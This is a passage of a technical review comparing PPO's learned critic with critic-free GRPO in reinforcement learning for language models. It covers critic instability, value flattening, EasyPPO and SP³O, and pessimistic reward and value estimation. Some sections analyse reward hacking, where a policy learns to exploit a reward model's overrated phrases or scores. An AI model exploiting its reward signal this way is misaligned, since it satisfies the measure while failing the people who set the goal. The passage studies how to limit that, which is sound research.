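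They treat the choice between methods as a trade-off between bias and noise in the direction of the update. Common optimizers such as AdamW largely ignore the gradient's overall size, so the direction matters most. The cosine similarity between an estimated gradient and the true one is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a batch of B responses, its expected value is approximately

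c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here c is the cosine similarity between the method's average gradient and the true gradient, and ν measures the noise in a single response's estimate. A larger batch shrinks ν/B but cannot raise the ceiling set by c.

In a made-up example, PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 64 responses, the expected cosine is 0.50 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. With 4,096 responses, it is 0.79 for PPO and 0.90 for GRPO. The two methods have the same expected cosine at 1,500 responses.

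Wei and colleagues tested this account on two simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million episodes. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003. From update 500 onward, PPO's average gradient was always less accurate than GRPO's, and its noise was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. With α = 0.1, the direction also got worse during training. Heavy reliance on a critic can therefore misdirect updates more and more over time, even in a run that never collapses.

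In the language-model experiments, a three-billion-parameter model wrote answers of up to 4,096 tokens to mathematics problems, and a four-billion-parameter model ran commands over up to 64 turns in terminal tasks. The scores are averages, in percent, over five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks.

| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
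| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, GRPO needed 1,024 responses per update to outperform the version of PPO that relied most on its critic. It needed the same batch size to match PPO with α = 0.5, but only 256 responses to match PPO with α = 1.5. In the terminal tasks, it caught up only at 2,048 responses, the largest batch tested.

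These results suggest that relying less on a poor critic, or dropping it and using large batches, can limit the harm it does. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 scored almost the same as PPO with α = 1.5, so the remaining bias at α = 1.5 seems to have mattered little there. Yuan and colleagues found a clear drop in performance at λ = 1 on long mathematical reasoning, so the control-task result may not carry over to that setting.

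Large batches require more computation. In the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 responses per update scored slightly higher than GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The estimate leaves out about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. Adding all of it to this run would bring the total to 141, still less than half of GRPO's. At 2,048 responses per update, however, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

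The terminal results are less certain than the mathematics results because they come from one training run per setting. Their error bars cover repeated evaluations of the same trained model, so they don't include variation between training runs. Wei and colleagues also used one starting model for each kind of task.

Their critics received information that was hidden from the policy and that an RLHF critic would often lack: the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks. In mathematics, removing this information reduced the variance in returns that the critics explained at the last token from 97% to 53%, but the policies' average benchmark scores differed by at most 0.3 points. There was no such comparison for the terminal tasks, where a critic has far more to keep track of.

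The language-model runs also used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. They compare how well PPO and GRPO learn from a reliable reward, so they are only indirect evidence about the collapses that Lin and colleagues saw with a learned reward.

### What remains when the reward is learned

Removing the critic does not prevent overoptimization. GRPO, which has no critic, learns from differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so an error that raises all of those scores equally cancels out. But if the reward model overrates only the responses that use a certain phrase, those responses score above the group average and GRPO makes the phrase more common.

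Suppose three ordinary responses score 2 and a fourth scores 10 because it exploits the reward model. The advantages are −0.58 for each ordinary response and 1.73 for the exploit, as in the earlier group with one correct answer. Dividing by the standard deviation limits the size of the update, but the update still makes the exploit more likely.

The division can also magnify trivial differences. Scores of 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.01 produce the same four advantages, although the gap of 0.01 may be only noise in the reward model. A checker that gives only 0 or 1 avoids this, because any group of up to 16 responses that contains both scores has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. With continuous rewards, Wei and colleagues found that the spread in one simple control task was hundreds of thousands of times larger in some groups than in others. Dr. GRPO avoids the magnification by leaving out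 the division, but it still favours whatever the reward model overrates.

Changing λ in PPO doesn't keep the reward model's error out of the policy update. At λ = 1 the error enters through the observed return. At lower values much of it enters through the critic, because the critic learns to predict the reward model's scores, and even a perfect critic would predict the score the reward model gives to an exploit.

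*DeepSeekMath* paired GRPO with a learned reward model and kept a KL penalty. Its developers also tried retraining the reward model on the policy's newer responses, mixed with 10% older data, because the old one might no longer be adequate once the policy had changed. GRPO has since spread to general preference training, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits it with bringing the model closer to human preferences.

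Methods without a critic now dominate reinforcement learning for language models, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It covers reward hacking separately, as a problem of reward design. Much of the recent evidence on critics comes from tasks with rule-based checkers, where reward hacking is less pressing. Yuan and colleagues set their KL penalty to zero because a rule-based reward is harder to exploit than a learned one. When the reward comes from human preferences, the policy still needs some protection against the reward model's errors, with or without a critic.

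## Why the critic learns badly

The critic is trained by regression to predict values that change with the policy. The policy, by contrast, has a stable objective when the reward model is fixed, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out.

### A moving target

If the policy solves a problem 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the critic should predict 0.3 before the response begins. If the success rate later rises to 60%, that prediction is much too low, even though the critic hasn't changed. Predictions further into the response also go out of date. Once the policy learns to notice and correct its arithmetic slips, a slip in the second line lowers the expected return less than it used to.

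The critic therefore needs to learn quickly. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a command-line terminal, sets the critic's learning rate at 15 times the policy's. With a 27-billion-parameter model, a rate 10 times the policy's gave an explained variance of −39, meaning that the variance of the critic's prediction errors was 40 times that of the returns. Doubling that rate raised the explained variance to 0.11. A rate 30 times the policy's also shortened the critic's warm-up before PPO, so at least part of the benefit probably came from faster fitting in general. Lin and colleagues had also tried a higher critic learning rate but found no significant improvement.

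A learned reward makes the critic's target harder to predict. As the policy changes, it writes responses unlike those in the reward model's training comparisons, and their scores can be far off. These errors act like noise for the critic, even though the reward model always gives the same response the same score, because the critic predicts from an unfinished response. If one ending scores 2 and a nearly identical ending scores 7 because of a quirk in the reward model, the returns vary widely though quality hardly differs. According to *DVPO* (2025), such noisy supervision gives the critic's targets a high variance, which carries over to its gradients and destabilizes training.

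### Noisy returns

Critic training can also fail when the reward is reliable. Zhou and colleagues used only verifiable rewards in developing EasyPPO. They traced the instability to noisy returns from some prompts, which dominate the critic's updates, and to the usual treatment of truncated responses, which gives the critic the wrong target.

The problem with noisy returns follows from the critic's gradient. The critic's last layer computes V(s) = W·h from features h and weights W. With a loss of ½(V(s) − R)², where R is the return, the gradient with respect to W is (V(s) − R)h, and its squared length is (V(s) − R)²‖h‖².

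As with the critic's loss, the average of (V(s) − R)² is the critic's squared error plus the variance of the returns, because the luck of individual responses averages to zero. This gives

E‖gradient‖² = ‖h‖² [(V(s) − E[R|s])² + Var(R|s)]

Prompts with larger gradients change the critic more. Suppose two prompts have feature vectors of equal length and the critic's prediction error is 0.1 on each, but the returns have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the first prompt and 1 on the second. The squared gradient is proportional to the squared error plus the variance of the returns, which is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 for the first prompt and 0.01 + 1 = 1.01 for the second. The second prompt's squared gradient is therefore about 50 times as large, and its gradient about seven times as long, even though the critic's errors are equal.

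Nearly all of that extra gradient is noise, which would cancel out over enough responses, but a batch in Zhou and colleagues' coding runs had only 32 responses to each of 16 prompts. The imbalance also gets worse as the critic improves, because its prediction errors shrink while the noise does not.

To check this, Zhou and colleagues computed the critic gradient for each of 512 responses at three points in a coding run. Prompts with more variable returns tended to have larger gradients, and the relationship was stronger at the later points. The coding problems had continuous scores, and some allowed only small improvements while others allowed large ones. The pattern was less uniform on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

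### What happens when the critic never sees truncated responses

Training runs cap the length of a response, at 32,768 tokens in these coding experiments. The reward for a response that hits the cap can be misleading because the response is unfinished. Developers therefore often leave truncated responses out of the policy update, a practice known as overlong filtering. Leaving them out of the critic's training as well changes what the policy learns to maximize.

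Let C stand for the event that a response finishes before the cap. A critic that sees only finished responses learns E[R|s, C] instead of E[R|s]. If it learns this accurately, the average policy update over finished responses is

E[(R − E[R|s, C]) ∇log π(response|s) | s, C] = ∇E[R|s, C]

The right-hand side is the direction that most increases the reward given completion. The two sides match because this reward is the total contribution of finished responses divided by the probability of finishing. Differentiating the fraction produces a correction for changes in the probability of finishing, and subtracting the critic's prediction makes exactly this correction, so the policy gains nothing by finishing more often.

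In a hypothetical case, one policy finishes 90% of its responses and has an average reward of 0.5 on those, while another finishes 30% and averages 0.8. If unfinished responses get zero reward, the first policy has the higher overall average, 0.45 against 0.24, but it ranks lower when only finished responses are counted.

Suppose the critic instead trains on every response, while the policy update still omits the truncated ones. For the policy that finishes 90% of the time, an accurate critic predicts 0.45. Finished responses have an average advantage of 0.05, so PPO makes finishing more likely. With the filtered critic, their average advantage is zero. This analysis treats each response as a single action and ignores PPO's clipping and the KL penalty. Zhou and colleagues also note that the identity need not hold token by token.

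Their experiments on Qwen3.5-9B matched the prediction. With truncated responses filtered out of both networks' updates, the reward among finished responses improved, but the truncated share approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. With no filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the policy's updates worked best of the three, but the run still had a burst of truncation and a drop in reward near step 160.

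### The three repairs in EasyPPO

EasyPPO leaves the policy's side of PPO largely alone and changes the following:

- **Actor-only filtering.** Truncated responses stay in the critic's training and drop out of the policy's.
- **Noise-normalized regression.** Each prompt's critic loss is divided by the standard deviation of its returns, and the weights are rescaled to average 1. Before rescaling, this turns the 0.02 and 1.01 of the earlier example into 2 and 1.01. The best prediction for each prompt is still its average return. A minimum value for the standard deviation keeps prompts with identical returns from getting unlimited weight.
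- **Smaller critic mini-batches.** The critic makes four updates per batch instead of one, each on a quarter of the responses.

The mini-batches are smaller because of gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and a single extreme response stretches the gradient of a 512-response batch to 10. Clipping divides the whole gradient by 10, so the other 511 responses lose most of their effect. If the batch is split into four mini-batches, the three without the extreme response keep their full effect, but smaller mini-batches average out less noise.

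That drawback was serious without noise normalization. In the coding runs, performance dropped and recovered with one critic update per batch, but with four it collapsed and did not recover. With normalization, both kept their gains. Zhou and colleagues also compared 1 to 16 updates per batch. More updates brought the explained variance above zero sooner, but four and eight updates gave the highest values later in training.

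The main comparison covered open-ended coding problems (FrontierCS), competition mathematics (AIME 2024), and questions that the model answers by searching over several turns (Search-R1). The scores below, out of 100, come from each method's best checkpoint.

| Method | Coding | Mathematics | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO with actor-only filtering | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
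| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

HL-Gauss PPO's critic predicts probabilities for ranges of returns instead of a single number. VAPO ran without its extra training on correct answers.

EasyPPO's relative gains over PPO are 14.89% in coding, 2.28% in mathematics and 9.47% in search. These figures come from one run per method and task, so the mathematics gain of 1.46 points could easily be chance. They also compare best-checkpoint scores, which leave out any later collapse. Every baseline collapsed on at least one task, and plain PPO's search scores later fell to nearly zero on all seven test sets. EasyPPO did not collapse on any task. The repeated coding runs described earlier also favour EasyPPO.

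On its own, actor-only filtering raised the best scores in coding and search but lowered the best score in mathematics, where the run later collapsed. The critic changes therefore seem to matter more for stability than the filtering does.

PPO and EasyPPO both used λ = 1 in these experiments, so PPO's collapses did not depend on the bias that the critic's later predictions introduce when λ is below 1.

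### Predictions that stay flat

A critic can be stable and still fail to capture most of what happens within a response. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this value flattening in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They trained Qwen3 base models with four and eight billion parameters on mathematics problems, using a verifiable right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty.

To estimate the values independently of the critic, they stopped each of 64 responses at 19 points and had the policy finish it at least 128 times from each point. The share of correct endings estimates the true value at that point. These estimates often jumped from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions barely moved. As training went on, the critic got better at telling successful responses from failures, but its predictions varied less within each response.

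*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study with several of the same researchers and also a verifiable reward, gives an example. A response correctly derived sin² x = 0 and then claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.992 across this step, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Over a whole training run, the share of changes whose direction the critic got right fell from 50.34% to 45.91%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

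At λ = 1, a critic that predicts nearly the same value at every token in a response also gives those tokens nearly the same advantage, much as GRPO does. PPO then loses its main benefit over GRPO but still uses memory and computation for the critic.

The moving target does not fully explain the flatness. When Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed and trained critics on its responses, a standard critic still got the direction right only 50.5% of the time (95% confidence interval, 49.2% to 51.8%).

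Li and colleagues suggest two causes, starting with the critic's loss. With λ = 1 and a single reward at the end, every position in a response has the same target R. If vₜ is the prediction at position t and v̄ is the average prediction over the T positions, then

(1/T) Σ(vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(vₜ − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss directly penalizes predictions that change from token to token. In the capital-of-Australia example, the predictions were 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2, and the return was 1. Of the loss of 0.28, 0.22 comes from the average prediction being too low and 0.06 from the variation.

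However, this penalty favours flat predictions only while the critic can't tell which steps matter. Suppose half of the responses to a problem get a decisive step right and receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. A critic that predicts 0.5 both before and after the step has a loss of 0.25. A critic that recognizes whether the step is right can predict 0.5 before it and the correct reward after it. Its total loss is only 0.125, including a variance penalty of 0.06.

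The other proposed cause, the similarity between neighbouring states, makes such steps harder to learn. These states share all but one token, so the critic represents them in similar ways. Li and colleagues found that the gradients from nearby positions also point in similar directions, and that the similarity falls with distance. Thousands of positions therefore provide far less information than thousands of independent examples would, and an update at one position tends to shift the critic's estimates at neighbouring positions in the same direction.

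They also found flattening in FrozenLake, a grid game in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. There they could compare the critic's predictions with the true values, and the predictions became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew. The training settings stayed the same, so the critic probably also had less experience of each square in the larger grids.

### Training the critic on three positions

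To fix this, Li and colleagues propose SP³O, which applies the critic's loss at only three positions in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth position at 95%. The critic still makes a prediction at every token, and the policy's objective stays the same.

With the smaller model, the critic's squared error against the sampled values fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three positions. The policies also improved. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on seven mathematics benchmarks and on six benchmarks of other kinds of reasoning.

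| Model and test | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| 4B, other reasoning | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| 8B, mathematics | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| 8B, other reasoning | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

The gain over PPO in mathematics is about eight points for the smaller model and two for the larger. In further tests on the smaller model, the choice of positions mattered a great deal. Positions at 20%, 50% and 80% gave 44.7% accuracy in mathematics, but three random positions gave 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Leaving out the extra position near the end of long responses lowered accuracy to 44.1% and raised the rate of repetitive output from 1% to 18%.

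The result for random positions fits the proposed explanation poorly. Three random points in a long response are usually far apart, so they should also reduce the variance penalty and the overlap between updates. Li and colleagues see the advantage of well-spaced positions as a sign that correlation between states plays a role. Reliable coverage of the later part of the response may matter just as much, since covering that part generally gave better results in their placement tests.

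Wang and colleagues changed the form of the critic instead. Their critic outputs a number at each token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability of success. A total of 0 means 50%, and a total of 2 means 88%. This structure comes from Bayes' rule, under which each token changes the log-odds of success according to how much more likely that token is in successful responses than in failed ones.

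This critic raised average mathematics scores over PPO by 7.0 points on a four-billion-parameter model and by 8.4 points on an eight-billion-parameter one. In the fixed-policy test, however, it got the direction of change right only 52.7% of the time, slightly better than chance, so better tracking may not account for all of the gain.

### Noise from a learned reward

There is less evidence for learned rewards. *VRPO* (2025) describes how noisy rewards distort the advantages through GAE, so that PPO fails to emphasize the tokens that matter. To compensate, it proposes a stronger critic, guided by a frozen language model and limited in how much irrelevant information it can use. Such a critic might smooth out erratic scores, but not errors that the reward model makes consistently.

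*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the instability to the reward itself. Its reward model gives one learned score to the whole response, as in classical RLHF. The paper argues that when the critic is poor, this score dominates every token's advantage. If a response scores 4 and the critic's predictions range from 0.2 to 0.5, the advantages at λ = 1 range from 3.5 to 3.8. PPO then makes every token more likely, including the ones that made the response worse. If the predictions ranged from 3.5 to 4.5, some advantages would be positive and others negative.

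Chen and colleagues argue for this correlation theoretically but did not measure it. Their argument assumes that the critic's predictions are small compared with the reward over most of the response, which is plausible early in training but less so later. Their formula also corresponds to λ = 1, but they list λ = 0.95, at which the final reward reaches early tokens mostly through the critic.

The method divides the score among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. To estimate a sentence's influence, it creates up to three variants of the response, each with one word of that sentence deleted, and scores each one with the reward model. A small network then splits the sentence's share among its tokens. In practice, these shares become non-negative weights on a single advantage for the whole response, so the token advantages differ in size but all have the same sign.

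Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on a public set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, with a two-billion-parameter reward model. They compared their method with standard RLHF over three random seeds:

| Measure | Steps | Standard RLHF | S2T-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in PPO objective | 0–1,000 | 0.0113 | 0.0010 |
| Average change in PPO objective | 5,000–6,000 | 0.0111 | 0.0072 |
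| KL divergence from starting model | 5,000–6,000 | 0.0052 | 0.0084 |
| Variance of reward scores | 5,000–6,000 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The objective fluctuated less on average, especially early on, but the reported spreads are larger than the averages themselves. The reward scores became more variable, and the policy moved further from its starting model. A separate, larger reward model preferred the method's responses 51.1% of the time and those of standard RLHF 39.5% of the time. Each training step took 21.2 seconds instead of 11.7, mostly because of the extra scoring.

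The evidence about the critic itself comes from plots of the first 500 updates at several learning rates. The critic's loss fell under every method, and Chen and colleagues describe the fall as smoothest under theirs. They do not report explained variance, so it is unclear whether the critic's predictions improved or the returns just became easier to predict.

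## Pessimism about rewards and pessimism about values

A pessimistic rule ranks options by a lower confidence bound instead of a best estimate. A procedure for computing a 95% lower bound, for example, gives a value below the true one 95% of the time. Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 2.0 with a margin of error of 0.3, and response B has an estimate of 2.5 with a margin of 1.5. B has the higher estimate, but its lower bound is 1.0 and A's is 1.7, so a pessimistic rule ranks A first.

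RLHF can apply pessimism in two places. Pessimism about rewards lowers the score of a finished response when the reward model is uncertain about it, while pessimism about values lowers the critic's prediction for an unfinished response when the critic is uncertain.

Lin and colleagues conflated pessimism about rewards with pessimism about values. They presented the remedy as an answer to errors in value estimation, but described it as a conservative reward signal from an ensemble of reward models and cited three works for it. One of these, *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2021), combines value functions and uses no reward models. The other two are theoretical studies of learned rewards, and their main results do not involve a trained critic.

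### Where overestimates come from

Pessimism is a correction for overestimates, so its usefulness depends on which part of training produces them. In Q-learning the cause is well known. The algorithm trains a function Q(s, a) to predict the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Leaving out discounting, its training target is

r + max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be one whose error is positive. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.54. Q-learning puts this inflated number into its estimate for the current state, and from there it spreads to the states before it. Many actor-critic methods for robots have a similar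 bias, because they train the policy to choose the actions that the Q-function rates highest. Lee and colleagues list five earlier papers that used ensembles to counter it.

PPO's critic does not take a maximum over estimated values. It learns the average return of the current policy, so lucky responses raise its predictions and unlucky ones lower them. With λ = 1, its targets are correct on average for the policy that generated the batch. At lower values of λ, the targets include the critic's own predictions, but only for states that the policy reached, not for whichever alternative has the highest estimated value.

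The critic can still be wrong in either direction. Its predictions are too high just after the policy gets worse, and they were too low when Yuan and colleagues initialized the critic from a reward model that underrated unfinished responses. Pessimism would reduce the first error and increase the second.

A low prediction also has a different effect in PPO than in Q-learning, where lowering Q(s, a) makes action a less attractive. In PPO with λ = 1, the effect of lowering V(sₜ) cancels on average. Low predictions can steer the policy away from uncertain continuations only when λ is below 1, but a uniformly low critic then also pushes the policy towards stopping early.

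RLHF does maximize over noisy estimates, but in the policy's training against the reward model. With a KL penalty of strength η, the policy with the highest possible penalized reward is

π(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x) exp(r(x, a)/η)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two equally good responses, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low. The errors average zero. With η = 0.1, the best policy for these scores gives the overrated response 88% of the time, and the average error rises to 0.076.

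### An ensemble of value functions

Lee and colleagues worked on robots that learn from a stored dataset and then continue by trial and error. The second stage can ruin what the robot learned in the first. The robot reaches situations missing from the dataset, where the Q-function overestimates the value of unfamiliar actions. Later updates then build on those errors. In HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, fine-tuning on new experience alone cut the average return from about 4,500 to below 3,000.

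Their method has four parts:

1. Several agents learn separately from the stored data with conservative Q-learning (CQL). CQL adds a term to the critic's loss that lowers Q for actions missing from the data and raises it for actions in the data.
2. The method averages the agents' Q-functions. It also merges their policies into a single bell-shaped distribution over actions, with the same mean and variance as the mixture of the separate policies.
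3. The combined agent continues with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm without the conservative term, so the pessimism fades as new experience comes in.
4. A separate network estimates how much more common each sample is in the new experience than in the stored data. Training draws samples in proportion to this ratio and so reuses the stored samples that most resemble the robot's current behaviour.

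The pessimism comes from how each Q-function was trained. Averaging the Q-functions makes this pessimism more dependable, because an action that one Q-function overrates will often get a low value from the others. The method never takes the lowest of several estimates.

To check whether pessimism mattered, the researchers paired the same starting policy with either a CQL critic or a critic trained without pessimism. When the stored data came from random movements, which cover many actions, the two agents did about equally well. When the data came from more skilled and selective policies, the agent without pessimism lost its good starting policy, and its average return fell to zero at one point.

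The main tests used three simulated bodies that run, hop or walk, with stored data ranging from random movements to partly expert ones. With five agents in the ensemble and four runs per setting, the method beat the alternatives on most tasks, both in final performance and in how much new experience it needed. In one walking task, performance improved as the ensemble grew from one agent to two and then five. But two simpler ways of choosing samples gave slow and unstable progress even with the ensemble, so the sampling method was also important to the result.

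They also tested their method on three tasks in which a robot had to grasp or move objects using camera images. With four agents, it learned the tasks consistently within 40,000 to 80,000 additional steps. An agent that continued training with CQL using only new experience failed in some of its eight runs.

Of the three works, this is the closest to Lin and colleagues' problem, because bad value estimates were destroying a good policy. But the cause was different: the Q-functions had to estimate values for actions absent from their data, and those estimates then entered their own training targets, whereas PPO's critic trains on responses that the current policy has just generated. The rewards in these experiments also came from the task itself, so we can't learn anything about a reward model's errors from the results.

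### What the theory of pessimistic rewards proves

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) found that a reward model can fit the human comparisons well without leading to a good policy.

In a made-up example, responses A and B are compared 1,000 times, and A wins 600. Response C is compared with B once and wins. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a reward model, puts A's score about 0.41 above B's. It puts C's score as far above B's as the model allows, because a larger gap always makes C's one win more probable. A policy that maximizes the score will therefore choose C on the evidence of a single comparison.

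Zhu and colleagues analyse a simplified reward model, r(x, a) = θ·φ(x, a), where φ(x, a) is a fixed list of d features, such as the output of a language model with its last layer removed, and θ holds the weights to learn. Their algorithm starts from the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂ and collects every θ that is reasonably consistent with the comparisons. It scores each policy by the lowest average reward that any of these θ would give it, then picks the policy with the highest score.

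For this kind of model, the lowest average has a simple formula. Let φ̄(π) be the average features of the responses that policy π gives. Then the pessimistic value of the policy is

Ĵ(π) = θ̂·(φ̄(π) − v) − f ‖φ̄(π) − v‖

The vector v is a reference point, and f shrinks as the number of comparisons n grows. The norm is ‖z‖ = √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), where Σ is the average of (φ¹ − φ⁰)(φ¹ − φ⁰)ᵀ over the compared pairs, and φ¹ and φ⁰ are the features of the two responses in a pair. The penalty is large if the policy's responses differ from the reference point in ways that the two responses in a pair seldom differed from each other.

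The reference point is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Both have the same first feature, so comparing them gives information only about the second weight. The penalty on the first response would have no upper limit with v = 0, but setting v = (1, 0) cancels the shared feature and the norm is then at most 1.

When Σ is invertible, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy falls short of the best policy π\* by at most

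C √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)] × ‖φ̄(π\*) − v‖

where C is a constant and γ depends on the range of scores that the model allows. The last factor is the coverage condition. For the guarantee to be useful, this factor must stay bounded, which means that the comparisons must cover the kinds of responses the best policy gives on average. They don't need to cover every possible response. If coverage stays the same, four times as many comparisons cut the bound in half.

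Maximum likelihood has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which the policy that maximizes the ordinary score has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for any n above 1. In the same problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall is at most C log(1/δ)/√n with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic one by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same level of coverage.

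The algorithm is hard to apply to a full neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, as in InstructGPT, as a practical substitute, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. On this view, ordinary RLHF is already somewhat pessimistic about rewards. But the KL penalty depends only on the probabilities under the policy and the starting model, so it penalizes a change equally whether or not the reward model can score it accurately.

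These results treat a whole response as one action, and the algorithm selects the best policy directly. There are no unfinished responses to evaluate and no critic.

### Adding the KL penalty to the theory

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to the usual RLHF objective, average reward minus a KL penalty. Lin and colleagues cite the paper under its earlier title, *Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback*. Five of its eight authors also worked on Lin and colleagues' study.

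Let r\* be the true reward, r̂ an estimate of it, and J(π) the average true reward of policy π minus its KL penalty. If π̂ is the best policy for the estimated reward, then its shortfall against any other policy π is

J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π[r\* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r\*] − η KL(π‖π̂)

The middle term is the average amount by which the estimate r̂ exceeds the true reward on the chosen policy's responses. It tends to be positive because the policy was chosen to score well on r̂, as in the example with errors of 0.1. If r̂ is a lower bound on the true reward, this term can't be positive.

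The cost appears in the first term, since a lower bound also underrates the responses of the policy used for comparison. Suppose the ordinary reward estimate is never off by more than βΓ(x, a), where Γ measures how uncertain the estimate is for that response and β sets the width of the margin. Subtracting βΓ gives a lower bound, which is at most 2βΓ below the truth. With the same kind of features as before, this leads to their main result for learning from a fixed dataset. With probability at least 1 − δ,

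J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2β E_π‖φ(x, a) − v‖ − η KL(π‖π̂)

Σ is essentially a sum over the comparisons rather than an average, so the norm shrinks as data accumulate. The guarantee is useful for any comparison policy whose responses the data cover well.

Xiong and colleagues also analyse a version that subtracts one penalty from the policy's average reward instead of a separate penalty from each response's reward. Its bound is 2β‖φ̄(π) − v‖, which is never larger than the uncertainty term in the other bound. If v is the starting model's average feature vector, the bound for that model is zero, so with high probability the new policy is at least as good as the starting model by this measure, even if the data have poor coverage.

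The version that penalizes each response is easier to use because it produces an ordinary score that PPO can maximize. The uncertainty has no exact formula for neural networks, and Xiong and colleagues suggest reward ensembles as a heuristic.

The theorem assumes access to a procedure that finds the exact best policy for any reward. PPO only approximates this, so the theorem doesn't cover problems with PPO's critic. The paper's practical algorithms don't test the critic either, because they build on rejection sampling and on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate critic. Both theoretical works therefore support pessimistic rewards as protection against overoptimization, but neither shows that they would stabilize a critic.

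### Why the order of averaging and taking the minimum matters

Suppose several reward models score the same response, and Rᵢ is the score from model i. A system that is pessimistic about rewards might use the lowest score for each finished response. Its critic would then learn E[min Rᵢ], the average of these lowest scores over the ways the policy might finish the response. A system that is pessimistic about values could instead train one critic for each reward model and use the lowest prediction, min E[Rᵢ].

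The first number can never be higher than the second. For any ending, the lowest score is at most the score from model j, so

min Rᵢ ≤ Rⱼ

Averaging both sides over the endings gives E[min Rᵢ] ≤ E[Rⱼ]. This holds for every model j, including the one with the lowest average. Therefore

E[min Rᵢ] ≤ min E[Rᵢ]

The two sides are equal when the same model gives the lowest score to every ending, but they can be far apart when the models disagree about which endings are good. Suppose an unfinished response has two equally likely endings, and two reward models score them like this:

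| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ending B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The unfinished response is worth 0 under pessimism about rewards and 0.5 under pessimism about values. The difference can change what the policy learns. If another token would lead to a response that both models score 0.3, pessimism about rewards favours that token and pessimism about values does not.

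Which answer is better depends on the reward models' errors. If either model is right about both endings, the true average is 0.5 and pessimism about rewards is too cautious. If each model overrates a different bad ending, both endings are worth 0 and pessimism about values overestimates the average. The second case matters more for overoptimization because training pushes the policy towards responses with inflated scores.

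The same inequality explains why Xiong and colleagues got a tighter bound by penalizing the policy's average. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm also averages first and then takes the minimum, but over a continuous range of possible rewards instead of two models.

When all the critics in an ensemble train on one reward model, they estimate the same average, so their disagreement reflects critic error and is not evidence about whether the reward model is right. If the reward model gives an exploit a score of 10, well-trained critics will agree on 10.

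### Taking the lowest of several value estimates

In December 2025, *DVPO* reported a direct test of pessimism about values. One of its baselines, Robust Bellman PPO, gives the critic several output heads that each predict a value at every token. It uses the lowest prediction both as the value estimate and as the basis for the critic's training targets.

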